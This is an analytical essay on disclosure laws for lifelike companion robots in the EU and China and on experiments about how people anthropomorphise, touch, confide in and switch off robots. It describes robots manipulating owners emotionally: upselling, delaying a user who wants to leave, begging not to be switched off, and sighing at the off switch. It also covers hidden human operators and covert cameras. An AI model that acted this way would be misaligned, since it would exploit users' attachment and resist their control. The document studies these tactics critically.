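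The Commission says that the exception does not cover a robotic pet that looks very like the real animal and imitates the way pets behave with people. Nobody would mistake such a pet for a person, but some people might think it is alive. The standard American wording, that the user is not communicating with a human, would not correct that mistake. An'an, the robot panda cub in the Shenzhen nursing home, is less likely than a robotic cat to be taken for a live animal, because visitors do not expect to find a live panda there. Some residents with dementia might not make that inference, and in the EU the maker of either robot would be unwise to omit the notice.

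Delivering the notice is difficult. A robot cat that says it is a machine would be strange, but people might understand it. A tag on the collar helps only those who read it, and a resident who understood the notice at ten o'clock may have forgotten it by noon.

In all three cases, the duty to give notice is stronger for more realistic robots because there is less evidence to make a notice unnecessary. A manufacturer that hides the seams, warms the skin and improves the voice loses its best arguments for the exception. It can leave the machinery visible or tell people explicitly. This seems a sensible way to distribute the burden, since the most convincing machines are the most likely to mislead, though it requires companies that sell an illusion to interrupt it.

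### Three Chinese instruments

China has three relevant instruments, which differ in legal force and in the machines they cover.

| Instrument | Issued by | Status in early December 2026 | Covers | What people must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services | Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies | In force since 15 July | Services that simulate a person and provide sustained emotional interaction | They are dealing with AI, not a person |
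| Ethics guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots | Ministry of Science and Technology | Published 30 November, as guidance | Intelligent robots, humanoid or not | A visible marker identifies the robot |
| Mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Not in force; plan to draft it open for comment 3–9 December | Humanoid robots | Continuous prompts while the robot is on |

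### The Interim Measures and emotional dependence

The Interim Measures never mention robots. Their final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers "services", while the Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft covered "products or services". A manufacturer could argue that the change excludes hardware, but a robot that converses through a company's servers also provides a service, and Chinese commentators have treated such machines as covered. 界面's *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026) surveyed AI toys and found that most of those aimed at minors did not yet meet the Measures. In Legal Daily's *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li applied the Measures to companion robots but wanted more detailed standards and liability rules.

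The Measures probably don't cover a robotic pet that only purrs, because they apply to services that simulate the personality, thinking and communication style of a natural person. The EU's rule is wider on this point.

Article 18 of the Measures requires providers to tell users that they are interacting with AI and not a natural person. It makes no exception for cases where this is obvious, so Nell's owner would get the notice too. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind the user to watch the time. In a five-hour conversation, he would get reminders at two hours and four hours. If he shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must prominently remind him that the content comes from AI, which means it has to monitor him for those signs.

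The rules on conduct go much further than the notice. A provider must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, aim to replace their social contacts, or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Nell's emotional pitch for the $600 upgrade is the kind of thing these rules cover, even though he knows Nell is a machine. If he tells Nell to switch off, the service must stop promptly and may not delay him by continuing the conversation, so "stay a little longer" would be a violation.

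The Measures prohibit providers from offering minors virtual relatives or partners. This could be a problem for UBTECH's plan to donate customised robots to children who grow up apart from a parent. If the Measures cover the robot and it plays the absent parent, it would seem to be a prohibited virtual relative, even if the company clearly explains that it is a machine.

It is uncertain how strictly the authorities will apply the Measures. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" is unclear and providers have to interpret it themselves. Two large Chinese chatbot services, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-made personas around the July deadline but kept their general assistants. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives. These services are chatbots, but a robot company could also remove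 a persona that robot owners have become attached to.

The Measures also treat vulnerable people rather crudely, giving special protections to minors and the elderly. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise this reliance on a single criterion and propose taking mental condition into account. The owner's mother would be protected because of her age, but a 50-year-old visitor with early dementia would not.

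### Visible markers and a planned standard for humanoids

The science ministry's guidelines apply earlier, during research and development. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), they call for robots to carry prominent, easily identifiable markers showing what they are. They also say developers should not hide that a robot isn't human, or purposely give it a human identity that leads people to mistake it for a person. Gao Xuesong, a researcher quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), argues that people can decide for themselves how to interact with a robot only once they know it is one.

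A lifelike companion is hard to mark as a robot. A badge on a jacket disappears when the owner undresses the robot, and a mark on the face spoils the likeness the customer paid for. How much likeness the guidelines allow is also debatable. The U1's pores and fingerprints imitate a human body, but a manufacturer could argue that this is different from imitating human identity, as long as the marker prevents people from mistaking the robot for a human. That argument would be harder to make for a robot that copies a particular person.

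Under the guidelines, developers of robots intended for emotional interaction or long-term companionship should also assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty in leaving, according to Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026). They should build in ways to exit an interaction and to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment. A company that trained Nell's model to maximise minutes of conversation would break that rule even if everything Nell said were true. An outsider could not tell this from Nell's behaviour alone and would need to know what the company had rewarded in training.

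The industry ministry's standard would be mandatory, but it has not been written yet. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) explains that from 3 to 9 December the public can comment on the plan to draft it. Under the plan, a humanoid would have to indicate that it is a robot the whole time it is switched on. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact beforehand, and a single control would turn off the emotional mode. The standard would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship and prohibit robots from inducing dependence. It is one of nine planned for humanoids. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it.

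The effect of these requirements depends on how the drafters define their terms. A small light could count as a continuous prompt without interrupting anyone, while a sentence repeated every minute would disrupt conversation. Requiring confirmation before intimate contact makes sense for sex but would be tiresome before every hug. Such confirmation would also differ from the "boundaries" of RealDoll's robots, which make the machine appear to refuse. The Chinese plan protects the person's wishes and doesn't require the robot to display any of its own.

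The emotional-mode switch would help owners judge a robot's claims about its inner life. If Nell's owner can turn its affection off and on with a button, he has good evidence that the affection is a feature of the product, though he may never press the button. It is also unclear what the switch should turn off. Nell might stop saying that it missed him but still smile when he comes in, so the standard would have to specify whether the switch controls the robot's face as well as its words.

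### Beyond the fact of being a machine

The EU and China are partly responding to different risks. The Commission ties the disclosure duty to the chance that somebody will mistake a machine for a person or an animal, which rises with realism. Attachment may not rise with realism in the same way. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that a chatbot without a body can attract more emotional projection than a robot because it leaves more to the imagination. They offer this as lawyers' analysis, without experimental evidence. If they are right, making a robot look more mechanical would make people less likely to mistake it for a person or an animal, but not necessarily less dependent on it.

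Neither Article 50 nor the Interim Measures expressly forbids a robot from telling an adult that it missed him. Under Article 50, Nell could say so right after a valid notice. In China, the company would risk a violation if such remarks induced dependence or manipulated him into a harmful decision, but not simply because they were false. EU consumer law may help against misleading advertising. The Commission notes that this law prohibits traders from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, and that its information duties apply even when it is obvious that the consumer is interacting with AI. A promise of unconditional love might be misleading, though a seller would probably reply that no reasonable customer takes it literally.

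The Chinese rules address dependence more directly than the EU's. The EU's main response, in Article 50 of the AI Act, is a reminder that the user is dealing with an AI. The Act also prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability, but only when these distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A single $600 sale might not meet that threshold. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would bring heavier obligations.

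Both systems regulate hidden operation mostly through rules other than the notice. In China, the Interim Measures restrict sharing conversation data with third parties and require separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal data from those conversations. The planned standard would add automatic safeguards in private settings. The EU relies mostly on data protection law, which Italy's regulator has used to fine the maker of the chatbot companion Replika €5 million. Article 50(3) of the AI Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. A nursing home would have to tell its residents if its robot read their emotions from their faces, but a man who used the same robot at home would not have to tell his mother, because personal use is exempt.

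The sanctions differ greatly. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement in the EU, and anyone affected can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a robot startup with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

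Where no other Chinese law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures impose fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to correct them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms life or health. The ordinary maximum is less than the price of the cheapest U1. The authorities' power to order a manufacturer to stop the service is a greater threat to it than the fines. If a robot depends on the company's servers, such an order could silence every unit already sold, including those their owners had come to rely on.

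## How a lifelike body affects what people believe

The European Commission treats a more lifelike machine as more likely to be mistaken for a person. But 段, 王 and colleagues suspect that people may become more attached to a chatbot without a body than to a machine with one. Psychologists have tested parts of both ideas. Their experiments have a large weakness here because most of the robots were small and visibly plastic, unlike a U1, which has pores and fingerprints.

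### Believing that a machine is a person, and treating it like one

When the owner's mother takes Nell for a woman, she has a false belief about whether it is a machine. Her son doesn't make this mistake, but he says goodnight to Nell and feels rude leaving the room while it is talking. A visiting grandchild might know that Nell is a robot and still think that it gets sad, which is a belief about its inner life.

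In the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon found that people often behave like the son. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that computer presented the questions than when a different one did, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. When asked, participants denied that they would be polite to a computer. Nass and Moon called such behaviour mindless, meaning that a cue triggers a social rule in people before they consider whether it makes sense for a machine.

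Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, explain that language, interactivity and a role that people usually fill can be enough to make people respond socially to a machine. The evolutionary explanation is that for thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the brain never had to learn to tell real social cues from fake ones. The computers in the early experiments had no faces, but Nell provides the same cues and adds a face, a voice and a hand that people can hold.

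Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors determine how strongly people anthropomorphize things. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind. People know most about being human, so they apply that knowledge to whatever looks or moves like a human. The second is the wish to understand and predict. If Nell suddenly goes quiet, "it's sulking" is a quicker explanation than a guess about its software. The third is the need for company, which makes lonely people more inclined to see an object as a companion. Nell's owner lives alone with a talking humanoid whose workings he cannot see, so the theory predicts that he will be strongly inclined to anthropomorphize it. All three factors can apply even if he knows that Nell is a machine.

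There is good evidence that knowing a partner is a machine changes some of people's responses but not others. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well. The artificial partners included chatbots and virtual humans as well as robots. People disclosed about as much to machines as to humans (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations) and took similar risks in trusting them (0.02). They were much less generous or helpful to machines (0.65) and saw them as much less capable of acting intentionally (0.71).

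So a man can tell Nell about his divorce as freely as he would tell a friend, while still thinking of Nell as something quite different. This fits the Threshold Model of Social Influence, a theory that Zhou and colleagues describe. In this theory, people's automatic reactions are the same whether they believe they face a human or a machine, but their deliberate reactions are stronger when they believe they face a human.

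A body in the room may even make the difference between humans and machines more obvious. The gap in perceived agency between them was 1.25 standard deviations in face-to-face studies, against a non-significant 0.37 for interactions through a computer. The face-to-face figure comes from only four studies and is very imprecise. It may also depend on robots looking like robots. People found machines clearly less likeable than humans when the two looked different, by 0.54 standard deviations, but the gap was only 0.06 when their appearances matched. This doesn't show that perceived agency follows the same pattern, but if it does, the difference would be less obvious with a U1 than with a plastic robot.

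### A robot in the room and a robot on a screen

For years the usual view was that physical presence makes a robot more influential. In a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, Jamy Li found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when physically present than when shown on a screen. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* reports a well-known experiment in which people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but were more willing to carry out an odd request when it was in the room.

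Newer reviews find that a robot's physical presence has much less effect. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, pooled experiments that compared the same type of robot in the room and on a screen or in virtual reality. Across 11 studies with 642 people, physical presence had almost no correlation with how humanlike people found the robot (−0.02). It had no significant effect on engagement or on social presence, the sense of being with a real social partner. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants, found that physical presence had no significant overall effect on people's acceptance of robots.

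A body may still matter despite these null results. Esterwood and colleagues' 95% interval for social presence runs from −0.41 to 0.16, which is wide enough to include a substantial effect, and the individual studies disagreed more than chance would explain. Some experiments do find differences. *Are robots social beings* (2025) links physical embodiment to higher reported social presence, and in *Does the Goal Matter?* the form of an artificial agent's embodiment affected how humanlike and likeable people found it. Other experiments found no measurable effect of a robot's presence. In *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people followed the gaze of a robot in the room no differently from that of a virtual agent, and rated the robot no more alive or likeable. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people's odds of accepting a cookie from a robot did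 not differ significantly between meeting it in person and seeing it on a screen, whereas the odds of accepting one from a human were about five times higher in person.

Touch may explain part of the disagreement. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) cites earlier work in which a physical body raised social presence when people could touch the robot, but had no effect or lowered it when touch was restricted. People may be disappointed by a body they can see but not touch. If that is right, experiments in which people sit across a table from a robot will underestimate the social presence of Nell, which its owner can hug.

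These experiments give only weak support to the lawyers' suggestion that chatbots attract more projection. They don't show a dependable advantage for having a body, or any advantage for lacking one, and they mostly measured impressions after short meetings. They also measured how humanlike a robot seems to people who can see that it is a robot, not whether the owner's mother will mistake Nell for a woman.

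### Touching a robot, switching it off and confiding in it

*Touching a Mechanical Body* (Li, Ju and Reeves, 2017) tested whether rules about touching other people's bodies also apply to robots. In the study, 31 people took an anatomy lesson with NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. The robot asked each person to touch 13 parts of its body and to point at the same parts, while a sensor on the person's fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal (here meaning alertness of any kind, including embarrassment). Touching parts that people rarely touch on each other, such as the buttocks and genitals, produced more arousal than touching the hands or feet, and 26 of the 31 showed this pattern. Pointing produced no such difference. NAO has no modelled buttocks or genitals, so participants were reacting to touching the places on its plastic surface where those parts would be.

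The result was statistically fragile, with a p-value of 0.049 against the usual limit of 0.05, so a replication matters. In *Touching a Mechanical Body*, Maj, Grzybowicz and colleagues (2023) repeated a modified version of the experiment with Pepper, a robot about twice NAO's height, and 141 participants with usable data. They again found more arousal for the less accessible parts, though the effect was small. In the instructions, some people saw the name of a body part, such as "eye" or "thigh", and others saw only a number. Names produced more arousal than numbers, but in a closer analysis this held only when the robot was introduced as Adam, not when the same robot was introduced as Ada. People's reactions therefore depend on both the robot's body and what they are told about it. Maj and colleagues cite another experiment in which people hesitated more before hitting a robotic insect with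 a mallet if it had a name and a backstory, and Nell has both, including a brother and a childhood by the sea.

In the Pepper experiment, participants' opinions made no detectable difference to their arousal. It had almost no correlation with negative attitudes to robots (−0.07) or with the belief that human nature is unique (−0.06). Maj and colleagues asked about these opinions only afterwards, so the experience could have influenced the answers. Still, the result is what one would expect if the reaction is automatic and depends little on opinions about machines.

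A robot's words can also change what people do to it. Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week and play a question game with NAO. An experimenter then told each of them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot did not object. Those who switched it off waited 10 seconds on average if it had objected and under 5 if it had not.

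Their reasons varied. Some felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will, which suggests they took its fear at least half seriously. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of pressing something wrong. Still, 30 of the 43 switched it off. Sympathy had even less effect in an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, in which researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot receiving the electric shocks. Many participants were visibly uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in Milgram's comparable version with a human victim.

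The objecting robot claimed outright to have an inner life, but a milder claim can also influence people. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025) had 135 people play a guessing game with Misty, a desktop robot with big eyes and a childlike voice. Misty then urged them to get up and walk during a break of about five minutes. One group heard that this would make Misty happy, and the other heard about research on health. The first group stayed active for 207 seconds on average and the second for 164. The groups gave equally low ratings to statements such as "the robot tried to manipulate me", so people can apparently act on a robot's professed feelings without feeling pressured.

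The exercise was good for the participants, but the method doesn't depend on that, and the same sentence could be used to sell a $600 memory upgrade. However, when 66 of the participants came back a week later, both groups moved less than before, probably because the novelty had worn off. Misty also looked slightly concerned when it spoke of its happiness and neutral when it spoke of health, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its words from that of its facial expression.

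What people confide seems to depend less on the listener's body. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) analysed three experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each participant answered personal questions from a human, the robot NAO and a smart speaker. A program grouped the answers by theme, and no theme was significantly more common with one listener than with another. The questions partly guaranteed this result, because people who are asked about money will talk about money. An earlier analysis of the same experiments found that people said less to the machines than to the human. The safest reading is that a robot's body would neither lead Nell's owner to more private subjects nor keep him from them, at least at a first meeting.

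### Children who think a robot has feelings

Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) came closest to separating what people believe about a robot's nature from what they believe about its inner life. Ninety children, aged 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet while it protested that this was unfair and that it was afraid of the dark. In long interviews afterwards, most said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. Most also thought that people could buy and sell it and that it had no right to vote or to be paid.

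Those answers make sense only if the children knew they had met a robot. A notice that Robovie was a machine would have told them nothing new, yet most of them believed something about its inner life that their parents would presumably want to correct. The 15-year-olds were less likely to believe this than the younger children, but more than half of them still did. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) list what kind of thing something is as only one consideration in how people judge its moral standing. A child can be sure that Robovie is a robot and still object to putting it in the closet because it seemed frightened.

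### Warmth, breathing, gaze and sighs as claims

Robovie and NAO said they were afraid. A more lifelike body can suggest similar things without stating them. Suppose an update makes Nell's chest rise and fall, and Nell sighs when its owner reaches for the off switch. Both the breathing and the sigh carry meanings that people have learned from living bodies.

| Cue | What it usually tells people | What it may reflect in a robot |
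|---|---|---|
| Warm skin | The body is alive | A heater is on |
| Breathing | The body is alive and needs air | A motor is repeating a movement |
| Gaze | Someone is looking and paying attention | A camera points that way, or the eyes are only for show |
| A sigh | Someone is tired, sad or disappointed | Software has selected a sound |

Designers can test a lifelike cue by checking whether it varies with anything real in the machine. If Nell turns its head towards whoever its microphones are picking up, the movement accurately shows what it is processing, even though it looks like interest. Breathing could be informative too, if the chest moved only while Nell was recording. A sigh at the off switch, however, corresponds to nothing that the owner would recognise as sadness. Designers can therefore keep many lifelike cues and make them honest by tying each one to the function it suggests.

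Rules about words may also fail to cover such cues. China's Interim Measures forbid a service from continuing a conversation to delay a user who wants to leave, but it is unclear whether a sigh counts as conversation. It is an ethical question whether the sigh still deceives an owner who knows how it works.

People may also judge bad behaviour more leniently when the agent has a body. *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* summarises an experiment by Correia and colleagues in which people rated a selfish agent more negatively when it had no body than when it had one. If this holds for robots at home, an owner may forgive a sales pitch from Nell that would annoy him if it came from the app.

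### XPeng cuts open a robot to prove that nobody is inside

The people in all these experiments knew they were dealing with a machine. In November 2025, a large audience was unsure. The Chinese carmaker XPeng showed a humanoid called IRON at an event in Guangzhou, where it walked across the stage like a fashion model. newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025) reports murmurs in the crowd that it was "just a woman in a suit", and a comment that one could see her ears. Within 24 hours, at another demonstration, an engineer cut open the robot's leg in front of reporters to show the wires and metal frame, and IRON then walked off the stage.

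XPeng had announced a robot, but viewers suspected it was a human. Disclosure laws address the opposite doubt, whether an apparent human is really a machine. In both cases, people can be mistaken because a convincing body makes the company's word about it less useful. An announcement would have been enough for a wheeled robot with a metal arm, but XPeng had to offer physical evidence that IRON was a machine.

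Even after that, some sceptics online proposed that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg, according to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike*. This is far-fetched but consistent with what they saw. Suppose a viewer initially thought there was a 50% chance of a robot, a 49% chance of a person with two ordinary legs and a 1% chance of a person with a prosthetic one. The cut rules out two ordinary legs, so the viewer should now be about 98% sure that it is a robot (50 out of the remaining 51). Someone who also suspected trickery with the video would be less sure.

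Most viewers saw IRON for only a few minutes, from a distance or on a screen. An owner who charges a robot every night can much more easily tell that it is a machine. The people around him may not be able to tell, and they can't reasonably ask to look inside it. XPeng plans to use IRON first in shops, offices and showrooms, where nearly everyone who meets it will be a stranger. Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* quotes the company's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, as saying that full synthetic skin makes the robot "feel warmer and more intimate" and that robots will in future be "life partners and colleagues". That skin also hides the machinery, which is why the engineer had to cut through it.

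### Cameras that do not look like eyes

Opening a robot can show that nobody is inside, but it won't show a layperson what the robot records or who is steering it. A lifelike body makes both harder to guess.

People normally judge what someone can see by looking at their eyes. This roughly works for a robot with a camera in each eye, so its owner can tell when he is in view. It fails with Nell's chest camera, as it does with the robot in Danaher's example that averts its eyes and keeps recording. If the lens looks like a button on Nell's blouse, the owner has no reason to think about it. Closed eyelids are misleading in the same way if they suggest sleep while another camera is running. A visible shutter over each lens would help, as would a rule that the eyes close only when every camera is off.

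Touch is even easier to overlook as a source of data, because a person stroking a robot's fur sees no lens or microphone. Li and colleagues list a teddy bear robot called Huggable, which its developers proposed for two roles. It would comfort children in hospital while gathering data on them, and it would let a distant adult interact with a child. In the second role, it would send the operator data on how the child is touching it. There may be good medical reasons for that, but a child who hugs a bear will not expect an adult to receive data about the hug. The U1's heartbeat sensors raise the same issue for adults.

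### The person operating the robot from another room

Some robots exist so that a person can speak through them. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes an android for remote communication, which its developers tried out in public spaces and in education, including with children. Household robots can have remote operators too. When the company 1X opened orders for its household humanoid Neo in October 2025, it offered to have its staff take control for chores that the robot couldn't yet do alone. An owner who arranges such a session knows that a stranger will be looking round his kitchen, but a guest who arrives halfway through does not.

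It is difficult to detect when a person is secretly operating a robot, and the experiments in this field inadvertently show why. In the studies of touch, switching off, exercise and confiding described above, an experimenter controlled the robot or triggered its actions, which psychologists call a Wizard-of-Oz design. Horstmann and colleagues told participants that the instructor could neither hear nor see them, but the experimenter was choosing the robot's replies from a separate room. Misty's operator also worked in secret. The researchers had reasons for this and explained the purpose at the end, but a company that used the same set-up in a home would have no routine for doing so.

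Robovie, too, had hidden human controllers. Most of the children thought they could trust it with secrets, but any secret they told it would have reached an adult they could not see. They were wrong to believe that the robot had feelings and that they were alone with it.

A robot's conversation isn't a reliable clue either. In Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, people rated qualities such as rapport and empathy about as highly in machines as in humans, whether the machine ran by itself or a hidden person controlled it. These comparisons were with human partners and didn't test whether anyone could spot an operator. A fluent language model leaves the owner with even less to go on. If the technician takes over Nell's voice mid-conversation, the face, skin and name stay the same.

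## What happens when a robot says it is a machine

A lifelike body and a fluent voice give people reasons to think that a robot is alive or has feelings, which they may doubt once the robot says it is a machine. To measure the effect of this disclosure alone, psychologists keep the robot's behaviour the same for everyone and change only what people learn about it. The sessions usually last less than an hour and people answer questions immediately afterwards, so the results describe first meetings.

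### Telling children that a robot cannot think or feel

Early attempts to tell children that a robot was a machine had little effect. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, researchers introduced a robot to some children as a social agent and to others as a machine. They expected the first group to look at the robot more, laugh more and say goodbye when they left. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the introduction did not affect whether children thought the robot had thoughts and emotions, and that the only change in their behaviour was a subtle one in where they looked. It also reviews an experiment in which children saw someone program a robot and heard how it worked, but still credited it with feelings and free will.

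Van Straten and colleagues suspected that children in these experiments had been told the wrong fact. Children can accept that people built a robot and also believe that it has a mind, as most of the children who met Robovie did. Children who hear how a robot is programmed learn that it is a machine, but not whether it has an inner life.

Their own experiment therefore addressed inner life directly. Each of 144 children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with the small humanoid NAO, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. NAO said the same things to every child, but an experimenter sitting beside it interrupted 14 times. After NAO asked about favourite colours, for example, she told half the children that machines don't like or dislike anything, and the other half that there are more colours than anyone could think of. Her remarks were equally long in both groups, so the interruptions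 alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

The children then rated statements about NAO from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The last column gives partial eta squared, which here is the share of the total variation in children's scores associated with their group.

| What children rated | Unrelated remarks | Told about missing capacities | Share of variation |
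|---|---|---|---|
| NAO thinks, chooses and has feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| NAO is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| NAO is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| I trust NAO | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| I feel close to NAO | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not significant) |

The effect on beliefs about NAO's mind is very large, but the questions closely matched what the experimenter had just said, so some children may only have been repeating it. Scores on a second scale, which overlapped less with the experimenter's words, also fell, from 3.53 to 2.22. Children also placed NAO on a nine-point line from human (1) to machine (9). The informed group had learned that NAO feels nothing, but their average was 6.0, only one point above the midpoint, compared with 5.0 for the others.

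The fall in trust is harder to interpret. One of the statements was that NAO could keep a secret. An assistant was controlling the robot remotely, and most children did not notice, so some distrust was reasonable. But the experimenter had not told them about the remote control. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought NAO was withholding the facts that the experimenter supplied.

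### When the robot does the telling

Van Straten and colleagues had a human make the disclosure for two reasons. Children find an adult more credible than a robot, and a robot seems self-aware when it explains that it has no self-awareness. Nell would also seem self-aware if it said "I have no sense of who I am", because the sentence sounds like the product of reflection.

*Transparent robots* (2023) reports an experiment in which 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot. The robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than the others did.

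The experiments don't establish whether the statement has more effect when the robot makes it, because they also differed in what the children heard and how many took part. Closeness dropped by 0.14 points in the 2020 experiment, too little to rule out chance with 144 children. A small effect may have been present then but detectable only with a larger sample. To test whether the messenger matters, researchers would have to assign the messenger at random.

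The result complicates a hopeful conclusion from van Straten's doctoral research. In *Children and robots future friends* (University of Amsterdam, 2021), she argues that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the technology, so it may be possible to get the benefits of such relationships without deceiving anyone. That can still be true if children feel a little less close to the robot, as long as they feel close enough to benefit.

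*The wizard and I* (2022) describes an experiment in which 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a NAO robot that a person controlled remotely, either visibly or covertly. Children who could see that someone was controlling the robot thought it less autonomous and less humanlike, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. A child could reasonably trust the person at the controls. But the finding also suggests that Nell's owner could learn about the technician, correctly conclude that Nell doesn't always choose its own words, and still confide in it as much as before.

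All these children were between 7 and 10, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a 58-year-old man or his mother. Research on adults has often varied something other than disclosure. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, for instance, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) did the opposite and tried to make people believe that a robot was making its own decisions. A good test for older people would include some with failing memory and would ask them again later in the day what they had been talking to. An immediate questionnaire would not show whether they remembered, which is where the mother is most likely to fail.

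### Robots that tell personal stories

Nell's persona talks about its brother and its childhood by the sea, and it doesn't deny having an inner life. Psychologists call sharing personal information "self-disclosure", even when a robot's information is invented. Here, "personal stories" means this kind of sharing, to avoid confusion with disclosing that the partner is a machine.

Between people, sharing something personal builds closeness, partly because listeners share something personal in return. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) reviews a 2016 experiment that found a similar effect with a robot. High-school students felt closer to a robot that said it felt worry, embarrassment, stress and loneliness than to one that stuck to facts, and they trusted it more. The robot had none of those feelings, so false claims produced the closeness and trust its makers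 would have wanted.

Van Straten and colleagues then tried personal statements that were true. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 293 children aged 7 to 10 put eight questions to NAO in a conversation of three or four minutes. Some heard neutral facts, such as that newer robots would come along. Others heard that the researchers would replace NAO if it began to malfunction, with confiding phrases such as "I usually don't talk about this". The children recognised the difference, but it had no effect on closeness or trust. Asking the children questions about themselves did raise their trust in the robot, though this accounted for only 3% of the variation.

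True statements about a robot's limits can make children more willing to befriend robots with those limits. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, a 2019 experiment with a small robot called Tega, some children learned that the robot had limited hearing. Van Straten and colleagues note that these children were keener to become friends with robots that cannot hear well. Children in the experiment generally felt about as close to Tega as to a pet, a favourite toy or a parent, and they did not confuse it with a human.

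The results with adults conflict. In *Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) showed 918 people in Japan a three-minute silent video of a character talking about work through text boxes. Viewers felt more empathy when the character shared something personal that was relevant to the conversation, and less when it shared nothing. Whether the character looked like a human or a robot made no overall difference. But the viewers didn't meet a machine and couldn't reply to the character, and feeling empathy for a character on a screen is very different from having a relationship with one.

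Personal stories backfired in a more realistic experiment. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 adults sort pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside a robot arm that sorted pipes and made small talk using a language model. For half of them, the arm drew on a list of fictional experiences and past conversations with other people. Coders rated 46% of its remarks to this group as personal to some degree, compared with 17% of its remarks to the other group.

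People told the more talkative arm less about themselves. The odds of a more personal remark were about 37% lower (model coefficient −0.46), though the gap narrowed when the arm asked them a direct question. After adjustment for their backgrounds, participants also rated it about 0.9 points lower as a teammate on a seven-point scale, and lower by a similar amount for coordination on a five-point scale. They did not clearly feel more or less connected to it.

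Pineda and colleagues offer three explanations. Personal stories may sound wrong coming from an industrial arm. They may also seem fake, and one participant ignored the arm's questions about hobbies and favourite colours because it obviously had neither. Finally, a robot that repeats what other people have told it gives its listener a good reason to keep quiet, and one participant in the talkative group stopped confiding for that reason.

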